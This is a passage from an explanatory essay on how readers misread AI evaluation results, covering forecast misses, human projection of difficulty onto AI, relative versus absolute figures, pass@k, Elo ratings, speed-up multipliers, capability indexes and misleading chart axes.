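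*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with the length of tasks that AI completes inside AI companies and found it far too optimistic. At an 80% success rate, its time horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark results were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41.

Mowshowitz and Naam could both be right, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks for the people in charge even if it can't complete a long project by itself. A reader who knows only that *AI 2027* was "ahead of schedule" or "behind schedule" doesn't know which prediction that description refers to.

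High benchmark scores can create false expectations about ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anyone who took a top index score to mean that a model could replace a colleague would have been wrong, though nobody had recorded such a forecast.

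### Judging AI by what people find hard

One source of mistaken expectations is the assumption that AI finds the same things difficult as people do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is the strength of the projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For example, if difficulty is the share of attempts that fail, 80% of people might fail a problem that an AI model fails only 20% of the time. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would then estimate the model's failure rate at 50%.

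To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. They measured how often adults got each one wrong, then gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly and did about as well on problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

Each of 911 people predicted ChatGPT's chance of success on ten problems. The average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right, because two errors cancelled out. People overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems, expecting it to get about 90% of the easiest ones right, and underestimated it on hard problems, expecting it to get only about 65% of the hardest ones right.

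Participants also drew the wrong conclusions from examples of ChatGPT's answers. A correct answer to a hard problem raised their confidence in it more than a correct answer to an easy one, and a mistake on an easy problem lowered their confidence more than a mistake on a hard one. But ChatGPT's mistakes had almost nothing to do with how hard people found the problem. The participants' reasoning makes sense for people, because someone who fails at simple sums will probably fail at algebra too.

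In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should solve a problem. Humans were better on the easy set (78% correct against 66%) and the AI was much better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of the participants who had used an AI with a name and a human-like manner wanted to give it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who had used an AI presented as a plain "black box".

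The third experiment used a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Most of its answers were very useful, but Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its wrong ones. These were all equally useless, though some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is an understandable mistake, while a recommendation for baby food is a strange one. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who had seen understandable mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones.

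*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

These experiments tested ordinary people's views of now very old models, and none of the participants was reading an evaluation report. But the same habit would probably mislead readers of evaluations. Many benchmarks consist of problems that people find very hard. A reader who projects human difficulty onto AI would expect a low score, be impressed by a high one, and then wrongly assume that the model can easily handle simpler office work.

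Projection can't explain every miss. Cotra extrapolated from past measurements, and the developers in METR's trial were judging tasks they knew in detail.

### Do people expect too much or too little?

If projection were the main cause of error, people would generally underestimate AI on benchmarks and overestimate it in real work. The recorded forecasts only partly fit that pattern. METR's first trial fits, as does Naam's comparison with tasks inside AI companies. But AI sped up research at Anthropic, which is also real work, sooner than *AI 2027* predicted. *AI 2027*'s benchmark predictions for 2025 were too high, and Cotra's forecast looked too low in March 2026, but it isn't yet clear whether it was. There is good evidence that people overestimated how much the AI tools of early 2025 would help experienced developers, but not that they overestimate or underestimate AI in general.

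These comparisons are also not all independent. The 88 experts in METR's trial were all forecasting the same outcome, so their shared error is closer to one miss than to 88. Several of the other comparisons come from *AI 2027*, and two more come from Cotra. None of these forecasts came from a sample of the general public.

Most of these cases are known because someone chose to write about them, and people are more likely to write about a forecast that was badly wrong than one that was roughly right. Cotra revisited the January forecast ten months early because it already seemed too low. METR's first trial is less open to this selection effect, because Becker and colleagues collected the developers' forecasts before assigning the tasks and could have reported them whatever the result.

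## Confusion between percentages, ratios and rates

A reader with a sound expectation can still misjudge a result by mistaking its unit. If b is the baseline score and n is the new score, both written as fractions of 1, a report can express the gap between them in three ways:

absolute change = n − b

ratio of correct answers = n / b

reduction in errors = (n − b) / (1 − b)

The three can look very different. Suppose an AI system and a group of physicians diagnose the same two sets of cases, one very hard and the other more typical, with these results:

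| | Very hard cases | More typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians correct | 36% | 47% |
| Absolute change | 47 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Correct diagnoses | 2.3 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
| Wrong diagnoses | 73% fewer | 62% fewer |

A headline could truthfully use any figure in the last three rows. A reader who saw only "73% fewer errors" could not tell that physicians got most of the hard cases wrong, because the phrase would also be accurate if errors had fallen from 1% to 0.27%.

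The AI's lead also depends on which cases the testers choose. In this example, the AI scores 3 points lower on typical cases than on hard ones, while the physicians score 11 points higher, so the lead shrinks by 14 points. A hospital manager who wants to know what the system would add in everyday practice should look at the typical cases.

The ratio of two accuracy scores has a ceiling that depends on the baseline. Because no score can exceed 100%, a system can be right at most 2.8 times as often as physicians who score 36%, and at most 1.25 times as often as physicians who score 80%. A system described as "only 1.2 times as good" might be nearly perfect.

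### Experiments with relative and absolute figures

Patients and doctors judge the same treatment differently depending on how its results are presented. Farmer and colleagues, who ran the BBC mushroom experiment, summarize two earlier studies of this effect. In one, *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk* (1993), Malenka, Baron and colleagues gave patients hypothetical choices between medicines. When a medicine's benefit was described in relative terms, 57% chose it, compared with 15% when the benefit was described in absolute terms.

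Perneger and Agoritsas (2011), in *Doctors and patients' susceptibility to framing bias*, asked doctors and patients about a new drug that reduced deaths but had more side effects than existing drugs. Of the doctors who read the relative reduction in deaths, 94% agreed that the drug was effective, compared with 68% of those who read the absolute reduction (2 percentage points) and 52% of those who read the equivalent rise in survival. Patients were nearly as sensitive to the format, with 90% agreeing after the relative figure and 67% after the absolute one.

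One explanation is that a relative figure lets the reader imagine a large baseline. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, give the example of breast cancer screening, which supposedly cuts deaths from the disease by 25%. In the same data, deaths fall from 4 to 3 per 1,000 women, and few people who hear "25%" would guess that the starting number was so low.

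Other experiments suggest that the format does not always matter. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, asked 952 Michigan adults by telephone whether a friend should take a drug to prevent a crippling bone disease. Two-thirds said yes. Interviewers then told some of them that the drug would also double the friend's risk of breast cancer, and the share saying yes fell by more than two-thirds. It fell less among people told that the risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

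When the extra information was about a benefit, people were about as willing to recommend the drug whether they heard that it cut the risk of heart disease "by more than half" or from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. Hembroff and colleagues suggest that the absolute figures roughly matched what people already believed. The unequal denominators may also have made the benefit hard to see. Per 10,000 people, heart disease falls from 50 cases to 20 while breast cancer rises from 1 to 2, so the drug prevents 30 cases of heart disease for every case of breast cancer it causes. Even so, most people who heard both effects in relative terms advised against the drug. Twice as many recommended it when they heard both in absolute terms.

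A change in people's choices doesn't show which format they understood better. The best evidence on understanding in these studies is a less quoted result from Malenka and colleagues. They gave some people the baseline and the relative change, which is enough to work out the absolute benefit, but only 28% of them identified it correctly. So stating the baseline is not enough for readers who can't or won't do the arithmetic.

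Reviews of this research mostly favour absolute figures. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, conclude that relative figures tend to make effects seem larger and reduce understanding. They relied on their own knowledge of the literature rather than a systematic search, so they may have missed studies that disagree. They cite a systematic review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, which found that patients were 1.7 times as likely to understand a risk accurately if their information leaflets and other decision aids included numbers. They quote that figure without a baseline, so readers can't tell how many patients understood.

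None of these people were reading about AI, but the arithmetic problem is the same whether a drug cuts deaths by a quarter or a model cuts errors by a quarter. Readers probably know even less about an AI model's usual error rate than about a disease's usual death rate.

A report can also favour its author by giving benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. Brown and de Barra describe health advice that does this. One American panel reported that a type of bowel screening cut the risk of death by 59%, and that it perforated the bowel in about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations. An AI developer could announce that a new model "halves factual errors" while harmful answers rise "by only 0.2 percentage points". If errors fell from 0.4% to 0.2% and harmful answers rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, both would have changed by 0.2 percentage points.

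### Percent, percentage points and "1 in N"

Readers easily confuse percent with percentage points. Farmer and colleagues asked people who had read that a risk fell from 19 to 9 in 100 to state the relative reduction. The most common answer was 10%, the difference in percentage points, and the second most common was the correct one, roughly 50%. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that the question was ambiguous, so some respondents may have understood both units but misread which one the researchers wanted.

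The confusion can also make a large gain look smaller. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. The success rate had nearly tripled, from 26%. A reader who mistook this for a 50 percent rise would think the rate had started at about 51%.

Some formats meant to make results more concrete, such as the number needed to treat, are worse than percentages. The number needed to treat is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to benefit, and it equals 1 divided by the absolute change. In the diagnosis example, the equivalent is one extra correct diagnosis for every 2.1 very hard cases, or for every 3 typical ones. A bigger number means a smaller effect, the reverse of what most people expect. Trevena and colleagues report that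 patients understand this format poorly and that it may make a treatment seem more effective.

Rates written as "1 in N" are hard to compare because a smaller N means a higher rate. A model that misbehaves in 1 in 400 conversations does so more often than one that misbehaves in 1 in 1,000. The two rates are easier to compare when written as 25 in 10,000 and 10 in 10,000. Trevena and colleagues say there is strong evidence that the "1 in N" format is harder to understand and makes risks seem higher, and they advise never using it.

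*Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* (Waters, Foust and colleagues, 2021) gives the same advice about both formats and also warns against odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one. On the very hard cases in the diagnosis example, the odds are 83 to 17 for the AI and 36 to 64 for the physicians, which gives an odds ratio of 8.7. A reader who took that to mean the AI was 8.7 times as likely to be right would overstate the true ratio of 2.3 almost fourfold.

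Brown and de Barra see some value in the number needed to treat because it shows that not everyone benefits. They cite a review that reported a number of about four for exercise as a treatment for depression. For every four people who took up exercise, one improved meaningfully and three did not, which is easy to miss in a claim that exercise "reduces depression". A similar statement might be useful for an AI tool that gives most of its benefit to a minority of users, but "one in four users improved" would be clearer than a number needed to treat.

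### When the relative figure is more useful

Farmer and colleagues say that relative figures can sometimes be more useful than absolute numbers. "Unemployment rises by 18,000" may sound more alarming than it should, and a proportional change can put it in perspective. They also note that the risk of death on any one journey is tiny, but wearing a seatbelt is so easy that its relative benefit may be the better figure to report. For the same reason, an easy safeguard that halves a small chance of an AI-related disaster could be worth adopting.

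A relative figure is also useful to readers who know their own baseline. Waters and colleagues point out that a 50% reduction matters far less to someone whose risk is 4% than to someone whose risk is 40%. The first person's risk falls by 2 percentage points and the second's by 20, and each can work this out from the same relative figure. The absolute change from someone else's study would mislead at least one of them.

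This only works if the relative change is about the same at different baselines. In the diagnosis example, the absolute gap shrinks by almost a third between the very hard and the typical cases, but the reduction in errors only falls from 73% to 62%. Testers would have to check whether real results follow that pattern. If they do, a clinic that knows its own rate of misdiagnosis could learn more from the reduction in errors than from the absolute gap.

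### Accuracy and error rate

When an AI model is already very accurate, a small rise in accuracy can mean a large relative fall in errors. If its score goes from 98% to 99%, the number of correct answers grows by about 1%, but the number of errors halves. A company that uses the model to read 10,000 invoices a week then has 100 mistakes to find instead of 200.

Going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of correct answers but removes only about 2% of the errors. At high scores, the same two-point gain can halve the errors while barely changing the number of correct answers. A developer could therefore report that its models had "doubled their score" on a new, hard benchmark, then switch to "halved their errors" once scores were high, so that both gains sounded large. Both statements would be true, but readers couldn't use them to compare the two gains.

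Which figure matters depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. If someone has to fix every error, the error rate roughly measures their workload. If the model is used to search for a new drug and most of its suggestions will fail anyway, the number of successes matters more.

### One try, any try and every try

A model's accuracy also depends on how many tries it gets and how many of them must succeed. Suppose that a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem on each try, and that the tries are independent. With five tries:

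chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%

chance of success every time = 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

The same model could therefore score 70%, almost 100% or 17%. Researchers often call the "at least one" score pass@5, which few outsiders would understand. This score is a reasonable measure when answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that software can verify. It also suits some risk evaluations, because an attacker may need only one success. The "every time" score is a better measure for work that nobody checks, such as paying bills.

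In practice, tries are rarely independent. A model that always solves the same 70% of problems and always fails the rest would score 70% on all three measures. So the difference between the measures depends on how much the model's results on the same problem vary between tries, which a single try can't reveal.

Suppose a model answers 97% of a test's questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% if it must also be right on every repeated try and every close variant of the question. Its failure rate is 3% by the first standard and 14% by the second. Readers who saw only the first figure would not know that the model is unreliable on about one question in seven.

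Reliability matters especially for long tasks, where small failure rates compound. A model that must get 20 independent steps right, with a 97% chance at each, will finish only 54% of the time. A reader who sees a single-try score of 97% and expects the model to complete 97% of such tasks is confusing the success rate per step with the success rate per task.

### Rating points and win rates

Some leaderboards rank models by Elo rating, the chess-style score that also feeds into Artificial Analysis' index. Judges compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the ratings summarize who tends to win. The standard formula turns the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning:

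chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 10 points gives 51%, a lead of 100 gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Elo ratings predict how often judges will prefer one model's answer to another's, and the prediction depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If model A is rated 1,300 and model B 1,200, judges should prefer A's answer about 64% of the time, which means they would still prefer B's more than a third of the time. A's rating is 8% higher, but this doesn't mean A is 8% better, because the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the 8% to under 5% without changing either model's chance of winning.

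A win rate is a kind of probability of superiority, and it doesn't measure how much better the winning answers are. A model could win 64% of comparisons because its answers are slightly clearer, or because the other model sometimes makes disastrous mistakes. The actual win rate between two particular models may also differ from the one the formula predicts from their ratings.

### Speed-up multipliers

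Claims that AI makes work faster come either as time saved or as a multiple of speed. For a fixed task:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of time saved)

Saving 20% of the time makes the work 1.25 times as fast, saving half makes it twice as fast, and saving 90% makes it ten times as fast. The economists who forecast a 39% time saving in METR's first developer trial were therefore predicting that the work would go 1.64 times as fast. Work that is "40% faster" takes 29% less time.

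Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by a smaller factor if the rest takes as long as before. If programmers spend half their week writing code and AI lets them write it twice as fast, the same week's work takes three-quarters of the time, so the whole job is 1.33 times as fast.

#### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how widely such multiples can vary within one company. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in earlier years. In an internal test of how much each new model can speed up training code, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed to about 52 times.

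None of these figures measures how fast research is going. Engineers who write no code may still spend all day deciding what to build and checking the results, so an 80% share of the code doesn't mean 80% less work. The figure of 52 is the speed of a finished program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

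Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. If researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent on coding. The estimated increase stays between about 2.75-fold and 2.9-fold under a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other research work. It is more sensitive to the value of the code, since AI may write longer programs to do the same thing, and people may ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa calculates that if today's code is 1.8 times as long for the same function, the increase is only about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the model.

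Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that calculates the pace of research by multiplying researchers' output, raised to the power 0.55, by computing power, raised to the power 0.45. If computing power stays constant, a 2.8-fold increase in output makes research about 1.8 times as fast. AI could therefore increase the amount of code eightfold, researchers' output 2.8-fold and the pace of research 1.8-fold at the same time. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress, even though Kwa thinks each researcher's output had probably more than doubled.

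#### What people report about themselves

Surveys produce another set of multiples. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a difference, because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might get AI to build an interactive display of data in minutes instead of days, even though the display hardly matters to the project.

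Both figures could be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity gain of 4x in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post considers this very unlikely.

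#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic measured how fast the company's models were improving, using AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index made by Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before.

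The answer also depends on the choice of models and methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised it to 1.9.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This referred to an index whose rate of increase had roughly doubled. If it used to gain 10 points a year, it would now gain about 19. A reader could easily think instead that a new model takes half as long to build, or that the models are twice as good. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure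 how closely it tracks ability in the wider world.

Readers could make a similar mistake with METR's rough guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would be about 1.2. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

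Estimates of how much faster the researchers themselves must be working vary widely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in the pace of overall progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have increased by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that labour has now increased about 10 times.

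Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Under Kwa's simpler formula, researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. Cotra treats algorithms as only one part of progress and allows for ideas getting harder to find, while Kwa does neither. The published data aren't enough to determine which is more accurate, so readers can't treat "twice as fast" as a measurement of how much each researcher gets done.

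These distinctions matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on a doubling. As Cotra describes it, the company passes the threshold when overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

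METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with 1.97 but would have been equally consistent with 1.2.

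## Scales on which equal steps are not equal differences

Even with the units right, a reader still has to judge how far apart two results are. METR's estimate that Anthropic's index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before compares two distances on a scale. That comparison makes sense only if a one-point difference means about the same everywhere on the scale, and for most measures of AI, nobody knows whether it does.

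### Order, distance and ratio

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Someone who has passed grade 8 piano probably plays better than someone who has passed grade 4, but not twice as well, and the step from grade 7 to grade 8 may be much harder than the step from grade 1 to grade 2. An *interval* scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero, so a 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre one.

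As a count of correct answers, a benchmark score is on a ratio scale, because a model that gets 60 questions right has twice the score of one that gets 30. But readers usually care about the underlying ability, such as skill at mathematics, and as a measure of that the score is closer to ordinal. The model with 60 is probably better at mathematics, but how much better it looks depends on which questions the testers chose. If both models got the 20 easiest questions right, and the testers replaced those with 20 that neither could answer, the scores would fall to 40 and 10, and the ratio between them would rise from two to four without any change in either model.

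The claim that AI is "improving faster" also depends on equal steps in score being equal differences in ability. Suppose a company's best models in three successive years score 50%, 70% and 86% on the same test. The score rises by 20 percentage points from the first year to the second and by 16 from the second to the third. The smaller gain may not mean that progress has slowed, because scores can't go above 100% and the third model had less room to improve.

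### Log odds

A common way to deal with the limit is to convert percentages into log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of correct answers, written as a fraction of 1.

| Score | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |

The step from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log odds, while the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75, nearly twice as large despite being half as many percentage points. The three yearly models gain 0.85 in log odds in the first year and 0.97 in the second, so their progress speeds up on this scale even though it slows down in percentage points.

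Log odds are not the true scale of ability either. They undo the compression of differences near 100%, but they also magnify tiny differences there. A model that improves from 998 to 999 correct answers out of 1,000 gains 0.69 in log odds by answering one more question correctly, almost as much as a model that improves from 90% to 95%. At 100%, the log odds are infinite.

### Ceilings, floors and faulty questions

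Many tests have a real ceiling below 100% because some of their questions contain errors. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge published in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

If both models got every faulty question wrong, GPT-4 answered 92.4% of the sound questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 96.5%. That is a gain of 0.81 in log odds, compared with 0.37 for the raw scores. A reader who doesn't know about the errors will think that GPT-4.1 barely improved on GPT-4. Assuming that the models missed every faulty question is crude, since a model may sometimes match a wrong answer in the key, but even a small share of bad questions can halve the measured improvement.

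The bottom of the scale causes trouble too. Someone who guesses on a test with four options per question will get about 25%, so GPT-2's score of 32.4% on MMLU was only slightly better than chance. For WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a correction for both ends:

corrected score = (score − guessing level) / (highest possible score − guessing level)

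On MMLU, with a ceiling of 93.5%, this correction gives GPT-2 about 11% and GPT-3 about 28%. GPT-3's score is 1.35 times GPT-2's before the correction and 2.6 times after it. How many times better one model is than another therefore depends on where the scale's zero is set.

Near its ceiling, a benchmark also has few questions left that separate good models. In the mathematical model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading AI models. Questions that all of them get right, or all get wrong, give no information about which is best, and questions leaked into training data give less than they should. Suppose every leading model solves the same 900 questions on a 1,000-question test and fails the same 60. Only the other 40 can separate them, so a lead of 2 percentage points is a lead of 20 questions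 out of those 40.

### How a capability index is built

A capability index is supposed to get around the limits of any one test by combining many. Some indexes are simply weighted averages. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead adapts *item-response models*, which psychologists developed to compare people who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Its basic formula links a model's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of success:

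chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly the chance rises as ability increases. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a model two units above has an 88% chance. The log odds of success are a × (ability − difficulty), so under this formula each extra unit of ability adds the same amount, a, to a model's log odds on a given test.

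Epoch's index treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question, with the model's score as its chance of success. This allows comparisons between models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and 50% on a harder one, and both tests have a slope of 1. Model A is then one unit above the easy test and level with the harder one, so the tests are one unit apart. If model B takes only the harder test and scores 73%, it is one unit above model A, and its predicted score on the easy test is 88%.

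Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, looking for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The data can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

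On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public version of the index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's published score for GPT-4 on this version is 125.8. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the original scale and 19% higher on the public one, but neither percentage measures how much better GPT-5 is.

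Ho and colleagues admit that it is "unclear what exactly is meant" by a score of 3. One of the two ways they suggest to interpret such a score is to compare it with a familiar improvement. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.05 units, and OpenAI's o1-mini was about half a step above GPT-4. But people's impressions of a model also depend on its speed and price, which the index doesn't measure, and few people could say what a model two such steps above GPT-5 would be able to do.

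The other way is to convert the score into a time horizon. Their formula gives about 11 hours for a score of 3, but they call such conversions "fairly speculative".

A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models scored higher on a programming test than their overall scores predicted, and lower on a test that used images, while some of Google's models showed the reverse. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions and answers.

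Artificial Analysis' index is even harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65 is 25 points above the median for comparable models. That could be a lead of 25 points in each of the index's four areas, or 50 points in two of them and none in the others. Calling Fable 5.2 "63% better" would be a mistake, and a reader can't tell from the two scores alone whether 25 points represents a few months of progress or several years. The scores of older models would give some idea, but only if Artificial Analysis had tested them with the same version of the index.

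### Does general capability have a vertical axis?

These problems lead to the more radical objection that general capability has no good vertical axis at all. Two charts of the same models can have very different shapes. The best score on the original scale of Epoch's index rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, while time horizons rose exponentially. Yet Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon follows the index closely, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A rise of 0.55 units on the index corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long. The two charts therefore contain much the same information, even though progress looks steady on one and explosive on the other.

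More data of the same kind can't show which picture is right. The S-shaped curve in the item-response formula determines the size of the steps on the index, and a different curve could fit the scores about as well while changing the relative sizes of the steps. Even with the ideal curve, the index would measure only how well models answer benchmark questions. How that relates to useful or dangerous ability is a separate question, and the answer may vary by use.

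Many uses of an index don't need equal steps. Someone who wants to know which of two models is better needs only their order. Researchers can also ask how much less computing power a new model needs to reach the same score as an old one. Computing power has a true zero, so it makes sense to say "six times less". Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given score falls about sixfold each year, though their range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. Their method still depends partly on the score's scale, because it assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power.

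A smooth change of scale can turn a straight trend line into a gentle curve, so a claim that progress is gradually speeding up may depend on the choice of scale. But it can't put a sudden bend in a smooth trend. Epoch found such a bend in April 2024, after which the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast.

However, the tests themselves can cause a bend in the trend. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in 2024, around the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics and programming, where these models are strong. If the new benchmarks separated strong models more sharply than the old ones, part of the acceleration could be an artefact. When Epoch checked four measures in April 2026, it found an acceleration in three, all focused on programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on WeirdML, had risen at a constant rate, although it had only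 about a year of data from before reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also ran their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, which seems right. The bend is good evidence that AI models began to improve faster at programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence that AI in general now improves twice as fast.

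### What the axes of a chart do to readers

Most readers see these measures in charts, and a chart can mislead them about size even when every number is correct. The main experiments on this effect used data on epidemics, pollution and other subjects, not AI results. Charts of AI progress use the same kinds of axes, so similar errors are likely.

#### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so the marks might read 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how people read such charts. About 2,000 American residents saw the number of COVID-19 deaths over time, some on an ordinary axis and others on a logarithmic one. When asked which of two weeks had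 more deaths, 84% of those with the ordinary axis answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic axis. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions.

The effect on opinions is less certain. Romano and colleagues found that the axis changed people's policy preferences, but Sevi and colleagues, in a Canadian experiment published the same year, found no effect on support for confinement measures.

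Logarithmic axes are better than linear ones for checking whether a growth rate has changed, because a constant rate gives a straight line. However, readers may take the straight line to mean that the quantity grows by the same amount in each period.

#### Truncated axes

A truncated axis starts above zero, which makes differences look larger. If one model scores 60% and its successor scores 70%, the second bar is a sixth taller than the first when the axis starts at zero, and three times as tall when it starts at 55%.

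*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments in which people rated the same differences as larger when the axis was truncated. The effect appeared in 83.5% of participants. It persisted after the researchers had explained how truncation misleads. Doctoral students in quantitative subjects were also susceptible, though slightly less so than those in the humanities when neither group had been warned.

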